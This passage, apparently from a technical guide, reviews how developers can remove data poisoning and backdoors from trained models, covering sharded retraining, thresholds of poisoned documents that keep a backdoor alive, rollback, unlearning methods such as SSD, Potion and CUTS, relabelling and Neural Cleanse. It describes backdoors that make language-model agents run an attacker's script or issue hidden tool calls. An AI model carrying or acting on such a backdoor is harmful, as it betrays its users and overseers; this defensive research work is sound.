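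4. When a user submits an input, every model makes a prediction and the majority wins.
5. To delete a sample, the developer retrains only the model for that sample's shard, starting from the copy saved before the slice that contained it.

With 20 shards of equal size, deleting one sample means retraining on at most 5 percent of the data. The advantage shrinks quickly as the number of deletions grows. After k random deletions, the probability that a given shard contains none of the deleted samples is 0.95ᵏ, so on average the developer has to retrain a fraction 1 − 0.95ᵏ of the shards. The table compares this fraction with the speed-ups that Bourtoule and colleagues measured on Purchase (shopping records), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and ImageNet, using 20 shards of 50 slices each.

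| Samples deleted | Shards to retrain | Expected speed-up from shards alone | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20× | |
| 8 | 34% | 3.0× | 4.63× (Purchase) |
| 18 | 60% | 1.7× | 2.45× (SVHN) |
| 39 | 86% | 1.2× | 1.36× (ImageNet) |
| 100 | 99% | 1.0× | |

The saved slices presumably account for most of the difference between the last two columns. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops helping at about three deletions per shard, which is 60 deletions here. The formula gives 95 percent at that point. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists the same weakness among SISA's limitations.

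SISA can also reduce accuracy, because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. The loss was under 2 percentage points on Purchase and SVHN. On ImageNet it was 19.45 points, even when a prediction counted as correct if any of the model's five best guesses was right. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced the loss on complex tasks to about 2 points.

SISA is poorly suited to poisoning if the attacker scatters hundreds of samples across the dataset. It works better if the poison comes from one source stored in one shard. Bourtoule and colleagues describe a variant that groups the records people are most likely to withdraw, and a developer could group data from untrusted sources in the same way. For large language models, the method looks impractical whatever the attacker does, because each of twenty models would train without most of the text, and all twenty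 would have to run for every answer.

### How many missed samples bring the fault back

Retraining with some of the poison still in the dataset amounts to a new poisoning attack with fewer samples. Souly and colleagues ran the largest experiment so far on how many poisoned samples it takes to attack a language model. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, with about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. In each of these eight set-ups, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

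The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of the beginning of an ordinary text, the trigger, and several hundred random tokens. The researchers compared the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text looks random, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

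The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at all of them with 250 or 500, usually with increases well above 200. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, yet it was about as vulnerable. For that model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

This changes what counts as a good search for bad data. If the attacker planted N documents and the developer finds a fraction α of them, (1 − α)N remain. To keep that number at or below a safe limit T, the developer needs

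α ≥ 1 − T/N

Taking T as 100, the largest number that failed:

| Poisoned documents planted | Identified fraction needed |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 500 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

A search that finds 98 percent of 10,000 poisoned documents leaves 200, which may be enough. A developer can at best estimate N, so the table gives only a rough target.

Deleting only some of the poisoned documents makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out, because attackers can plant more than they need. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that 0.13 percent of comments posted on web pages would end up in a training corpus. At that rate, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. To have 250 left after a developer deletes 90 percent of them, the attacker would have to post on about 1.9 million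 pages.

The limit T varies between attacks. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, 50 to 90 poisoned samples were enough for an attack success rate above 80 percent, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. The step size mattered more than the amount of clean data. In their tests on 1,000 samples, the number of poisoned samples needed rose from 20 to 90 as they reduced the step size by a factor of 16. So a developer who retrains with different settings may change T without meaning to.

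Chance also matters near the limit. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to plant a hidden tool call, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. It too found that whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Near the limit, the outcome also depended on the random seed, which fixes the random choices in a training run. The training loss did not indicate the outcome. A retrained model may therefore pass the test by luck, and the backdoor may return if the developer trains again on the same data with another seed.

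Teaching a model more complicated behaviour seems to take more poisoned data. Hu and colleagues tried to make their agents download and run an attacker's script. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining tokens, or about 500,000 documents, and kept the later training stages clean. They gave the finished agent each test prompt 32 times and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once. The attack on the 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 92.7 percent of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request. The average success rate was 10.5 percent when the trigger was a rare string of characters, and individual runs ranged from 3.8 to 20.0 percent.

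The researchers then reduced the number of poisoned documents for the rare string, using one run at each level. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the attack's success rate was 1.4 percent, compared with 20.0 percent for the run with the full amount. A developer who retrained after deleting 99.5 percent of the poison might expect a similar result, with most of the danger from this attack removed but not all of it. The 1.4 percent is uncertain, because a run with 20 times as many poisoned documents had a lower rate, 0.8 percent, which the researchers attribute to noise.

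These results do not show what would happen in a frontier model. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the near-constant number holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Hu and colleagues poisoned the same share of the data at each model size, and the success rate with the file path rose from 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9 percent at 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent at 4 billion. They expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but have not tested them.

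Their experiment also shows that a backdoor may seem to be gone if a developer tests a retrained model only before fine-tuning. With the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model gave the attacker's command on 0.4 percent of prompts after pretraining and 13.1 percent after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues think the model first had to learn the conversation format.

General damage behaves differently from a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models became at predicting ordinary text when part of their training data was corrupt. If ε is the corrupt share, the relative increase in perplexity was roughly

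Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where C and a are constants fitted to the data. A simple argument gives a = 2. A small corrupt share moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε. At the best clean weights the loss curve is flat, so a small move raises the loss only by the square of its length. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with the size of the model and the length of training. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare but informative examples in the data make the simple argument fail.

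This kind of harm has no threshold, so every deletion helps. If a developer removes 80 percent of the corrupt data, 0.2ᵃ of the damage remains, which is 4 percent if a = 2, 20 percent if a = 1, and 45 percent if a = 0.5. A developer who has found most of the bad data can therefore expect retraining to repair much of the general damage but leave a backdoor in place.

When some poison may remain, it makes sense to delete more than the samples that look certain to be poisoned. A retraining run costs about the same whether the developer deletes 500 documents or 50,000, so the main drawback of deleting more is losing good data. Deleting a whole suspect source also removes poison that an investigator would not have recognised.

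### Continuing to train on clean data

Instead of starting again, the developer could delete the flagged samples and keep training the existing model on clean data, hoping that the backdoor fades. Souly and colleagues tried this with a Pythia model they had trained to switch to German after a trigger. Once the attack worked almost every time, they continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and the attack success rate fell slowly. In one test, they trained on five fully poisoned batches near the end of pretraining and then finished the run with clean data. The success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each drop of the same size took more steps than the one before.

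The speed also depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training data, even when the attack had worked equally well beforehand. They compared only three mixtures, so they did not claim to know why.

At first, some phrases that resembled the trigger also set off the backdoor. A little training on clean data stopped this, but the real trigger still worked. A developer who knows the trigger only approximately could see this improvement and think the backdoor was gone.

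Clean training worked better on a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero after about 100,000 clean samples. Examples that directly contradicted the backdoor worked much faster. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate was below 30 percent after 100 German questions with English answers.

Hu and colleagues' experiments show that a developer cannot count on further training with clean data to remove a backdoor. When the trigger was the file path, their 4-billion-parameter agent gave the attacker's command on 92.0 percent of prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after training on pairs of answers and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. All three stages used clean data, but none of that data targeted the backdoor. Ordinary further training may leave a backdoor in place if nothing in it trains the model to change that behaviour.

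### Rolling back to an older model

Rolling back to an earlier version needs no new training, so it is much faster than any of the repairs above. But the operator loses the improvements made since that version, including any security fixes, and may have to restore the prompts and software that worked with it.

Going back to an older model helps only if it predates the bad data. To judge that, the date the data was collected is more useful than the date someone discovered the problem. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports an example involving Nepenthes, a trap for web crawlers that generates endless pages of useless text. The paper identifies a Nepenthes page in FineWeb, a public dataset for training language models, and matches it, to the second, with a web crawl from 2025. A model whose training data ends in 2024 cannot have been trained on that page, but one released in 2026 might have been,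 even if nobody noticed anything wrong with it for months.

Ordinary performance tests will not identify the last clean version. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on general benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3 percent. If the developer knows the trigger, they can test each older model with it. Otherwise they have to rely on provenance records. An older model that was trained on only a few of the poisoned samples may be safe to use for now, but it is a doubtful starting point for new training, for the same reason as an early checkpoint.

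While the older model is in service, the developer still has to clean the dataset. Collecting the web data again and running it through the same filters is not enough. *Anti-AI in the Wild* rebuilt several such filtering pipelines and tested them on material designed to spoil training data. One pipeline, modelled on the one for the StarCoder2 programming models, kept 93.6 percent of the code from a project called Poison Fountain, although 66.5 percent of the audited code had defects. The paper recommends checking whether content is correct or where it came from, because filters that judge only surface quality let the harmful material through.

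## Removing the data's influence without full retraining

When full retraining costs too much and no older version of the model predates the bad data, the developer can try to alter the existing weights so that the flagged data stops affecting them. This is called machine unlearning, and its main advantage is speed. When Goel and colleagues compared methods on small image classifiers, retraining took 50 minutes on average and the fastest unlearning method took less than two. Whether unlearning also repairs the model depends on the attack and on how much of the bad data the developer has found.

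### The formal goal

Most unlearning methods come from privacy research. Bourtoule and colleagues required the same distribution of models as retraining without the deleted data would give. The usual definition for faster methods allows a small deviation from it. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the version that Neel and colleagues proposed in 2021. It uses these symbols:

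- D is the training data, F is the flagged part, and D∖F is everything else.
- A is the training algorithm, so A(D) is the old model.
- U is the unlearning method. It takes the old model, F and D, and returns a new model.
- R is any set of possible models, such as all those that put a certain photograph in class zero.

U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every D, F and R,

Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] + δ

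Pr[U(A(D), F, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ R] + δ

For any property, unlearning must produce models with that property about as often as retraining would. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small extra gap. If both are zero, the two procedures produce exactly the same distribution of models. If ε = 0.1, δ = 0.01, and 20 percent of retrained models put the photograph in class zero, then between 17.2 and 23.1 percent of unlearned models must do the same.

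Under this definition, the new model may still classify the flagged samples correctly. If a developer deletes one correctly labelled photograph of a cat, a retrained model will probably still recognise it, because it has learned from other photographs of cats. If the photograph was labelled "chair", a retrained model would not call it a chair, because only that sample taught the original model to do so. A developer therefore learns little from checking whether the model now fails on the flagged data.

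Researchers have proved guarantees about removing data's influence from some simple models. Many methods for deep networks have no such proof, so the developer has to test whether the removal worked.

### Untraining the samples or unlearning the behaviour

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that this definition covers only one of two problems called unlearning. They call it untraining, because it removes only the effect of having trained on the flagged samples. The other problem, for which they reserve the word "unlearning", is to remove the behaviour that those samples represent. If F_full is the set of all samples in D that teach the behaviour, found or not, the target is A(D∖F_full), and the method must reach it knowing only F. Since most papers use "unlearning" for both problems, "unlearning the behaviour" is a clearer name for the second.

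Suppose an attacker has poisoned 500 images and the developer has found 50. The target of untraining is a model trained on the other 450 poisoned images, which very likely has the backdoor, so even a perfect untraining method would leave the backdoor in place. To remove it, the developer needs a method that unlearns the behaviour, whose target is a model trained on none of the 500 images. The two targets are the same only when the developer has found every poisoned image (α = 1).

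Unlearning the behaviour is harder because the method has to generalise from the samples it gets, and those samples may fit more than one behaviour. If all 50 flagged images show trucks with the trigger in the corner, a method could damage the model's recognition of trucks and leave the trigger working. This is less likely if the flagged images are a random sample of the poison, as Goel and colleagues assume, than if they are a batch from one source.

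The distinction also affects testing. Privacy researchers often use a membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a given sample was in the training data, for instance by checking whether the model's loss on it is unusually low. A model could pass this test for all 50 flagged images and still keep the behavior it learned from the other 450. For a backdoor, the attack success rate is the better measure.

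Triantafillou and colleagues present an argument without experiments, and they describe their definition as a sketch. The definition does not cover general abilities, such as detecting edges in an image, which no particular subset of the data teaches. They also leave open a question for incident responders about when finding more of the bad data is worth the effort and when the developer can rely on the method to generalise.

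### How the main algorithms work

Gradient ascent is ordinary training run backwards on the flagged data:

new weights = old weights + step size × gradient of the loss on the flagged data

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe two versions. In the original, from 2021, the developer stores the gradients during training and later reverses the steps that involved flagged samples. This takes too much memory for a large model. In the later version, the developer computes new gradients from the current weights. The usual classification loss has no upper limit, so the procedure has no natural end point, and the weights it damages also help the model with other inputs. NegGrad+ reduces the damage by training on the remaining data at the same time. It minimises

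b × loss on the remaining data − (1 − b) × loss on the flagged data

where b is close to 1. Pawelczyk and colleagues used 0.999.

Developers can also fine-tune the model on the remaining data, much as Souly and colleagues did with clean text. Some variants change only the last few layers, either by continuing to train them (CFk) or by resetting them to random values and retraining them (EUk). Another variant adds random noise to each training step.

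SCRUB uses both sets of data and two copies of the model. One copy, the "teacher", stays fixed. The developer trains the other, the "student", in alternating steps:

1. On flagged samples, the student's output probabilities move away from the teacher's.
2. On the remaining samples, they move towards the teacher's, and the student also trains on the labels.

Overall, the student minimises

average over the remaining data of [KL(teacher‖student) + loss] − average over the flagged data of KL(teacher‖student)

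where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they agree. Goel and colleagues used the first kind of step only during the first 200 of 1,000 steps. If the remaining data still contains poison, the second kind of step trains the student to keep the backdoor.

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), by Foster and colleagues, involves no further training. It looks for weights that matter far more to the flagged data than to the dataset as a whole, and shrinks them:

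1. For each weight i, the software computes its importance to the flagged data, I_F,i. This is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, which approximates an entry on the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. A high value means that a small change in the weight would strongly affect the model on those samples.
2. It computes the same quantity for the whole training set, I_D,i.
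3. If I_F,i > t × I_D,i, where t is a threshold that the developer chooses, it multiplies the weight by

 β = min(λ × I_D,i ÷ I_F,i, 1)

 where λ controls how strongly it shrinks the weight. It leaves all other weights alone.

With invented numbers, t = 10 and λ = 1, three weights might change as follows:

| Old weight | Importance to flagged data | Importance to all data | Ratio | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
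| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 30 | 0.027 |
| −1.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 | −1.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.00012 | 0.00001 | 12 | 0.042 |

The first weight is plausibly part of a backdoor, and SSD nearly removes it. The second matters to both sets of data, so SSD keeps it. The third hardly matters to either, but its ratio is high because the denominator is tiny, so a small error in the estimate could make SSD shrink a weight that the model needs.

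Poison the developer missed has little effect on this calculation. If 450 of 50,000 images are unflagged poison, they make up less than 1 percent of the images averaged in I_D. SSD also never trains on them, so it cannot teach the model the backdoor again.

### When the developer has found all the poison

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight methods: fine-tuning, fine-tuning with noise, gradient ascent, EUk, CFk, SCRUB, NegGrad+ and SSD. They gave the methods every poisoned sample, which is the easiest case because untraining the samples and unlearning the behaviour are then the same goal. Each method could use up to 10 percent of the original training computation. They used ResNet-18, an image network, on CIFAR-10, and the 355-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 on IMDb film reviews. No method undid all the attacks, though the researchers did not run every method on every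 task.

The first attack was indiscriminate, meaning that the poison lowers accuracy on everything. With 1,250 poisoned images, the image classifier's accuracy on test images was:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, before any repair | 69.6% |
| After fine-tuning on the remaining data | 86.7% |
| After SCRUB | 84.2% |
| After CFk | 63.8% |
| After EUk | 43.3% |
| After gradient ascent or NegGrad+ | 10.0% |
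| Retrained without the poison | 89.2% |

Fine-tuning recovered most of the lost accuracy. SCRUB recovered about three quarters of the loss, according to Pawelczyk and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it "completely fails" against this attack. Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ left the classifier no more accurate than random guessing among ten classes. The attack was stronger than a realistic one because the researchers set no limit on how much the poisoned images could be changed.

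Fine-tuning, CFk and EUk did little or nothing to counter Witches' Brew, the attack that makes a model misclassify one chosen image. Gradient ascent removed some of the effect but lowered accuracy by well over 10 points. The evidence is more limited for this attack because it had worked on only about 30 of the 100 target images before any repair.

The researchers planted a backdoor in the language model by flipping the labels of all 355 training reviews that contained the word "Disney". None of the six methods they tried removed it. They suspect that EUk, which resets the last layers, badly damaged the model's ability to generate text.

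The last attack does no harm and serves as an audit. Its purpose is to leave a trace that a tester can look for after unlearning:

1. The tester adds random Gaussian noise ξ to some training images, records the noise, and trains the model on the noisy images.
2. The developer applies the unlearning method, with all the noisy images as flagged data.
3. For each original image, the tester computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. It shows how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly.
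4. The tester calculates a score, where s is the standard deviation of the noise and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient:

 score = (g · ξ) ÷ (s × ‖g‖)

If the model no longer depends on the noise, g and ξ are unrelated, and the scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a trace remains, the mean moves away from zero. In one test on ResNet-18, the mean was 0.35 from zero before unlearning and 0.23 after fine-tuning with noise. With noise the model had not been trained on, it was 0.01 from zero.

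The tester can turn the scores into a detection rate by setting a threshold that only 1 percent of fresh noise would pass. After perfect unlearning, 1 percent of the recorded noise would pass it too. The results for 750 noisy images were:

| Method | Accuracy on test images | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | | 2.8% |
| Fine-tuning | 90.2% | 2.8% |
| CFk | 90.2% | 2.7% |
| EUk | 88.8% | 2.6% |
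| NegGrad+ | 85.0% | 2.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| Fine-tuning with noise | 87.3% | 1.5% |
| Retraining | 89.9% | 1.0% (ideal) |

SSD also left a clear trace at every setting the researchers tried. Most of the methods did well on a standard membership inference attack, so an auditor who used only that test would have approved them. But an attacker can't necessarily use the traces the audit detects, so its result matters more to a developer who has to remove someone's private data than to one who needs to close a backdoor.

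Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. One is that poison moves the weights further than the same number of clean samples, so a method with a small budget cannot move them all the way back. They checked this by training a simple classifier on ResNet-18 features with and without 384 samples. The classifier's weights changed much more when the removed samples were poisoned than when they were random clean ones.

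The other explanation is that poison moves the weights at right angles to the directions in which clean data would move them, so training on clean data does not move them back. To test this, the researchers fitted a linear regression to 10,000 synthetic data points and added 1,000 poisoned ones. The gradients from clean data were nearly perpendicular to the change that would have undone the poison. For comparison, they removed enough clean points to require a change of the same size, and in that case the gradients pointed partly in the direction of the required change.

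This explanation is less convincing for deep networks. The regression used the indiscriminate attack, whose damage fine-tuning on clean data largely repaired in ResNet-18. The explanation also doesn't account for the failure of gradient ascent, which trains on the poisoned samples themselves.

### When some of the poison is missing

Goel and colleagues studied the more realistic case where α is below 1. They poisoned 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with the white-pixel trigger and flagged between 10 and 100 percent of them, in steps of 10. They measured how often the model classified triggered images correctly.

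Retraining without the flagged images did not help until the developer had identified at least 80 percent of the poisoned images. Fine-tuning and SCRUB also did poorly, as did "Bad Teacher", which trains the model to give random answers on the flagged data, since a random answer is rarely the right one. SSD removed the backdoor with only 50 of the 500 poisoned images identified. The pattern was the same when the researchers poisoned 100 or 1,000 images.

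SSD could do better than retraining because it did not learn from the 450 images the developer had missed. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 8.9 points, from 90.5 percent. On CIFAR-100, it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. The other methods caused almost no loss of accuracy in these tests.

The researchers also swapped the labels on half of the cat images and half of the dog images, 10 percent of the whole CIFAR-10 training set. Retraining improved steadily as α rose, because each deletion gives the correct labels a larger majority. At first, half of the 5,000 cats are labelled "dog", so the labels contain no information about which animal is which. Deleting half of the mislabelled images leaves a third of the remaining cats mislabelled, and deleting 80 percent leaves only a sixth. A backdoor, by contrast, can survive on a small number of samples because no other samples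 contradict them.

SSD gave no improvement on the swapped labels at any α. To find out why, Goel and colleagues examined the ratio I_F ÷ I_D that SSD computes for each weight. A few weights in the poisoned model had extreme ratios, up to about 800, while none in the model with swapped labels reached 200. A backdoor ties one simple pattern to one class, and apparently a few weights are enough for that. The confusion between cats and dogs is spread over many weights that the model also needs for other images, so SSD cannot shrink them without harming performance on those images.

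When SSD shrinks the outlying weights in the poisoned model, the backdoor disappears. This is good evidence that those weights were responsible for it, whereas the ratios alone would show only a correlation. The explanation for the swapped labels is more tentative.

In contrast to these results, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that SSD failed even when given all the poisoned data. They attribute the difference to their more adversarial attacks. Their image attacks had no fixed trigger, and Gaussian noise differs from one image to the next, so there may have been no small group of weights for SSD to find.

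SCRUB did well in one test when given only a little of the poisoned data. That test used PCam, a set of medical images with only two classes, so moving the model away from the attacker's label leaves only the correct one. A developer whose model makes yes-or-no decisions may therefore have more options than the CIFAR-10 results suggest.

A successful repair can also help find the remaining poison. After SSD, the model classified many of the poisoned training images correctly. A developer could compare its predictions with the labels in the dataset, inspect the images where they differ, and then retrain with a higher α.

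### Reducing the damage: Potion

In *Potion*, Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024) tried to reduce the loss of accuracy while keeping SSD's ability to work from a few samples. They changed how SSD measures importance and how the developer chooses the threshold.

An earlier variant of SSD replaced the squared gradient of the loss with the gradient of ‖f‖², where f is the model's list of output numbers for a sample and ‖f‖ is its Euclidean norm. Schoepf and colleagues use ‖f‖ without the square. The gradient of ‖f‖² is 2‖f‖ times the gradient of ‖f‖, so squaring makes samples with large outputs count more. This spreads the importance values further apart and puts more of them close to zero. As in the third row of the SSD example, a near-zero value in the denominator can make SSD dampen a useful weight.

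To choose the threshold, Goel and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings in each test. They scored each combination by the model's accuracy on validation data and by the share of flagged images whose predicted class changed. Schoepf and colleagues object that some poisoned images really belong to the attacker's target class. In CIFAR-10, about one in ten would. A repaired model should still assign those images to that class, so counting every change as a success also counts new errors as successes. Accuracy on the remaining training data is misleading too, because it falls when the model starts to classify undiscovered poisoned images correctly.

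Their own search starts with a mild setting and makes it gradually more aggressive until the model's agreement with the labels of the flagged data has fallen to 20 percent of its original value. The table shows averages over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three amounts of poison, and α from 0.1 to 1. "Healed" is the share of triggered images that the model classifies correctly, relative to a model that never saw the poison. The last two columns show the results when the developer had found just one poisoned image.

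| Method | Healed | Accuracy change (points) | Healed, one image found | Accuracy change (points), one image found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18.2% | 0 | 18.2% | 0 |
| Retraining on the remaining data | 40.7% | +0.04 | 19.5% | +0.1 |
| SSD | 83.4% | −5.7 | 18.2% | 0 |
| SSD with the new search | 87.5% | −3.8 | 18.2% | 0 |
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.4 | 68.0% | −1.3 |

With the earlier importance measure, the new search alone cut SSD's damage by about a third, to a loss of 2.6 points, which suggests that the old way of choosing settings was only part of the problem. Removing the square from the importance measure nearly halved the remaining loss. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, Potion took about 11 seconds, compared with 141 seconds for retraining.

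Schoepf and colleagues also tested a faint wave pattern across the whole image and a trigger that moves between corners. For these tests they used a Vision Transformer, which is a different type of image network, and the much larger ImageNet dataset. They report that the method worked in these tests without new settings. But all of these attacks repeat a recognisable pattern, so the results do not show that Potion can repair swapped labels or remove poison such as Witches' Brew.

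A 2025 follow-up by Schoepf and others, cited by Triantafillou and colleagues, examines this issue in terms of statistical regularity, or how much the corrupted samples resemble one another. When regularity is high, as with backdoors that use a fixed trigger, a few samples may give a method enough information about the rest. When it is low, as with random wrong labels, the model has to memorise each wrong label separately, so one label gives little information about the others.

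### Working without the training data: CUTS

SSD and Potion both need flagged samples and, in their usual form, the rest of the training data. An organisation that bought or downloaded a model may have neither. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, propose a method for this situation called CUTS (Corrective Unlearning in Task Space). The developer has to know what kind of corruption to look for, but not which training samples contained it:

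1. Collect a small set of images and corrupt them in the same way, for instance by adding the trigger and labelling them all class zero.
2. Fine-tune the faulty model on this set, so that the fault gets worse.
3. Subtract the faulty model's weights from those of the worse model. The difference shows the direction in which the corruption moves the weights.
4. Move the faulty model in the opposite direction:

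 repaired weights = faulty weights − c × (worse weights − faulty weights)

For a backdoor, the developer chooses the smallest c that lowers the attack success rate on the small set to 1 percent or less. The method assumes that the effects of clean and corrupt data on the weights are roughly additive, so the developer can subtract the effect of the corrupt data and keep that of the clean data. Earlier work suggests that this assumption holds better for models with extensive pretraining.

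Mozafari and colleagues tested CUTS on CLIP, a pretrained image model, after training the model on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with 2, 10 or 20 percent of the images poisoned. They scored each method out of 100 by multiplying accuracy on clean images by the share of triggered images that the model did not assign to the attacker's class. CUTS averaged 90.3, close to the 94.5 of a model trained without the poisoned images. Fine-tuning on a small clean set scored zero because the backdoor kept working. Potion averaged 54.5 and did badly at high poisoning rates. The comparison disadvantages Potion, which had no access to the remaining training data and whose developers had poisoned at most 2 percent of the images in their own tests on these datasets.

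CUTS also worked on random wrong labels. With 60 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, it raised CLIP's accuracy from 51.9 to 91.8 percent, compared with 94.2 percent for fine-tuning on a small set of correct labels and 98.4 percent for a model trained only on the correctly labelled images. On Clothing1M, a dataset with real labelling errors, CUTS raised accuracy from 66.4 to 69.3 percent, and fine-tuning raised it to 71.6. For wrong labels, fine-tuning is therefore worth trying first if the developer can get correct labels for a thousand or so images, but CUTS was far better against a backdoor.

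The gains were much smaller for networks that had started from random weights. In those tests, CUTS recovered on average 35 percent of the accuracy lost to wrong labels, compared with 31 percent for clean fine-tuning. The main limitation of CUTS in an incident is that the developer must be able to reproduce the fault. A developer who knows that the model sometimes misbehaves but has not found the trigger cannot build the set of images for the first step.

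### Evidence for language models

Goel, Schoepf, Mozafari and their colleagues ran these experiments on image classifiers. Of the studies that measured the removal of poison, only the one by Pawelczyk and colleagues included a language model, a GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Their results for it were discouraging. No method removed the "Disney" backdoor. They also ran the noise audit, adding noise to the model's internal representation of the words in 2.5 percent of the reviews. They used a threshold that 10 percent of fresh noise would pass, and the detection rate before unlearning was 14.3 percent. Fine-tuning with noise lowered it to about 11 percent but left the model with 81.4 percent accuracy, compared with 88.5 percent after retraining.

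Language models can also express the same thing in many ways. Triantafillou and colleagues describe 2025 experiments in which gradient ascent and NPO, a method derived from it, stopped a model from producing a particular text. The model then produced paraphrases containing the same unwanted knowledge, because the probability it had given to the original wording moved to similar wordings. A model with a backdoor might likewise stop issuing the attacker's exact command and issue an equivalent one. Testers therefore have to look for the behaviour in any wording, and should also check whether an attacker can bring it back.

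Applying SSD in full to a large language model would require calculating gradients for the whole dataset to measure each weight's importance to it. For a model that trained on each document about once, that takes roughly as much computation as the original training. The developer would therefore have to estimate the importances from a sample, which makes errors in small denominators more likely.

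Other work from 2026 focuses on the dataset. In "distributional unlearning," Allouah and colleagues look for a new data distribution that is far from the unwanted material and close to the material the developer wants to keep. Triantafillou and colleagues compare this approach with their own definition. The new distribution can help the developer decide what to delete beyond the flagged samples, but the developer still has to update the model to reflect the change.

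CUTS needs no pass over the training data, so it is more practical for large models. Earlier researchers had used the same kind of subtraction to make a language model's output less toxic, though some toxicity remained. A developer who knows the trigger could try it on a copy of the model with little effort. But the CUTS results come from classifiers with a fixed list of classes, and a chatbot's backdoor may involve long answers or a series of commands.

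## Correcting labels and training on counterexamples

Deletion and unlearning both aim for a model that never saw the bad data. If the developer knows what the model should have learned instead, they can teach it by correcting the bad samples or adding new ones that contradict them.

### Relabelling

Suppose a classifier for wildlife cameras has to tell wolves from dogs, and annotators labelled all 600 huskies in its training set "wolf". The developer finds 480 of them, so α = 0.8.

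| Repair | Huskies labelled "wolf" | Huskies labelled "dog" | Share with the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 0 | 0% |
| Delete the 480 | 120 | 0 | 0% |
| Correct the 480 | 120 | 480 | 80% |

With the usual classification loss, a model that could not tell one husky from another would learn to predict probabilities equal to the label shares. After deletion it would still call every husky a wolf, because no husky left in the dataset is labelled "dog". After correction it would give "dog" a probability of 80 percent. The difference would be smaller in a real network, which also learns from the other dogs and may memorise the 120 wrong labels. Deletion has a drawback even at α = 1, because it leaves no huskies in the dataset. The model then has to judge huskies by their resemblance to other animals, which is probably how the annotators went wrong.

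The advantage is smaller when the errors are scattered at random. If a share p of a class has the wrong label, the share still wrong after the repair is

after deletion: p(1 − α) ÷ (1 − pα)

after correction: p(1 − α)

In Goel and colleagues' test with swapped cat and dog labels, half the cats were mislabelled (p = 0.5). With 80 percent of the errors found, deleting them leaves 3,000 of the 5,000 cats, 17 percent of them mislabelled. Correcting them would keep all 5,000, with 10 percent mislabelled.

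An imprecise search also does less harm when flagged images are relabelled rather than deleted. To catch 500 poisoned images, Delta-Influence also flagged about 3,250 clean ones. Deleting everything flagged would discard the clean images too. An annotator can instead confirm their labels and keep them, but this means checking about 3,750 images.

None of this helps against poison such as Witches' Brew, whose labels are already right.

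### Neural Cleanse

As with the huskies, nothing in the dataset contradicts a backdoor. The developer can supply the contradiction by putting the trigger on clean images and keeping their correct labels. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, worked out in 2019 how to do this without the poisoned data and without knowing the trigger. The developer needs only the model and a set of correctly labelled images:

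1. For one class, the software searches for the smallest pattern that sends images of all other classes into it. It describes a pattern by a colour Δ and a mask value m between 0 and 1 for each pixel:

 new pixel = (1 − m) × old pixel + m × Δ

 It then adjusts m and Δ to minimise

 loss on the target class + λ × sum of all mask values

 where λ controls how strongly the search favours small patterns. The software adjusts λ as it goes, so that the pattern still works on more than 99 percent of the images.
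2. It repeats the search for every class. A class with a backdoor needs a much smaller pattern than the others, because the attacker has already trained a shortcut into the model.
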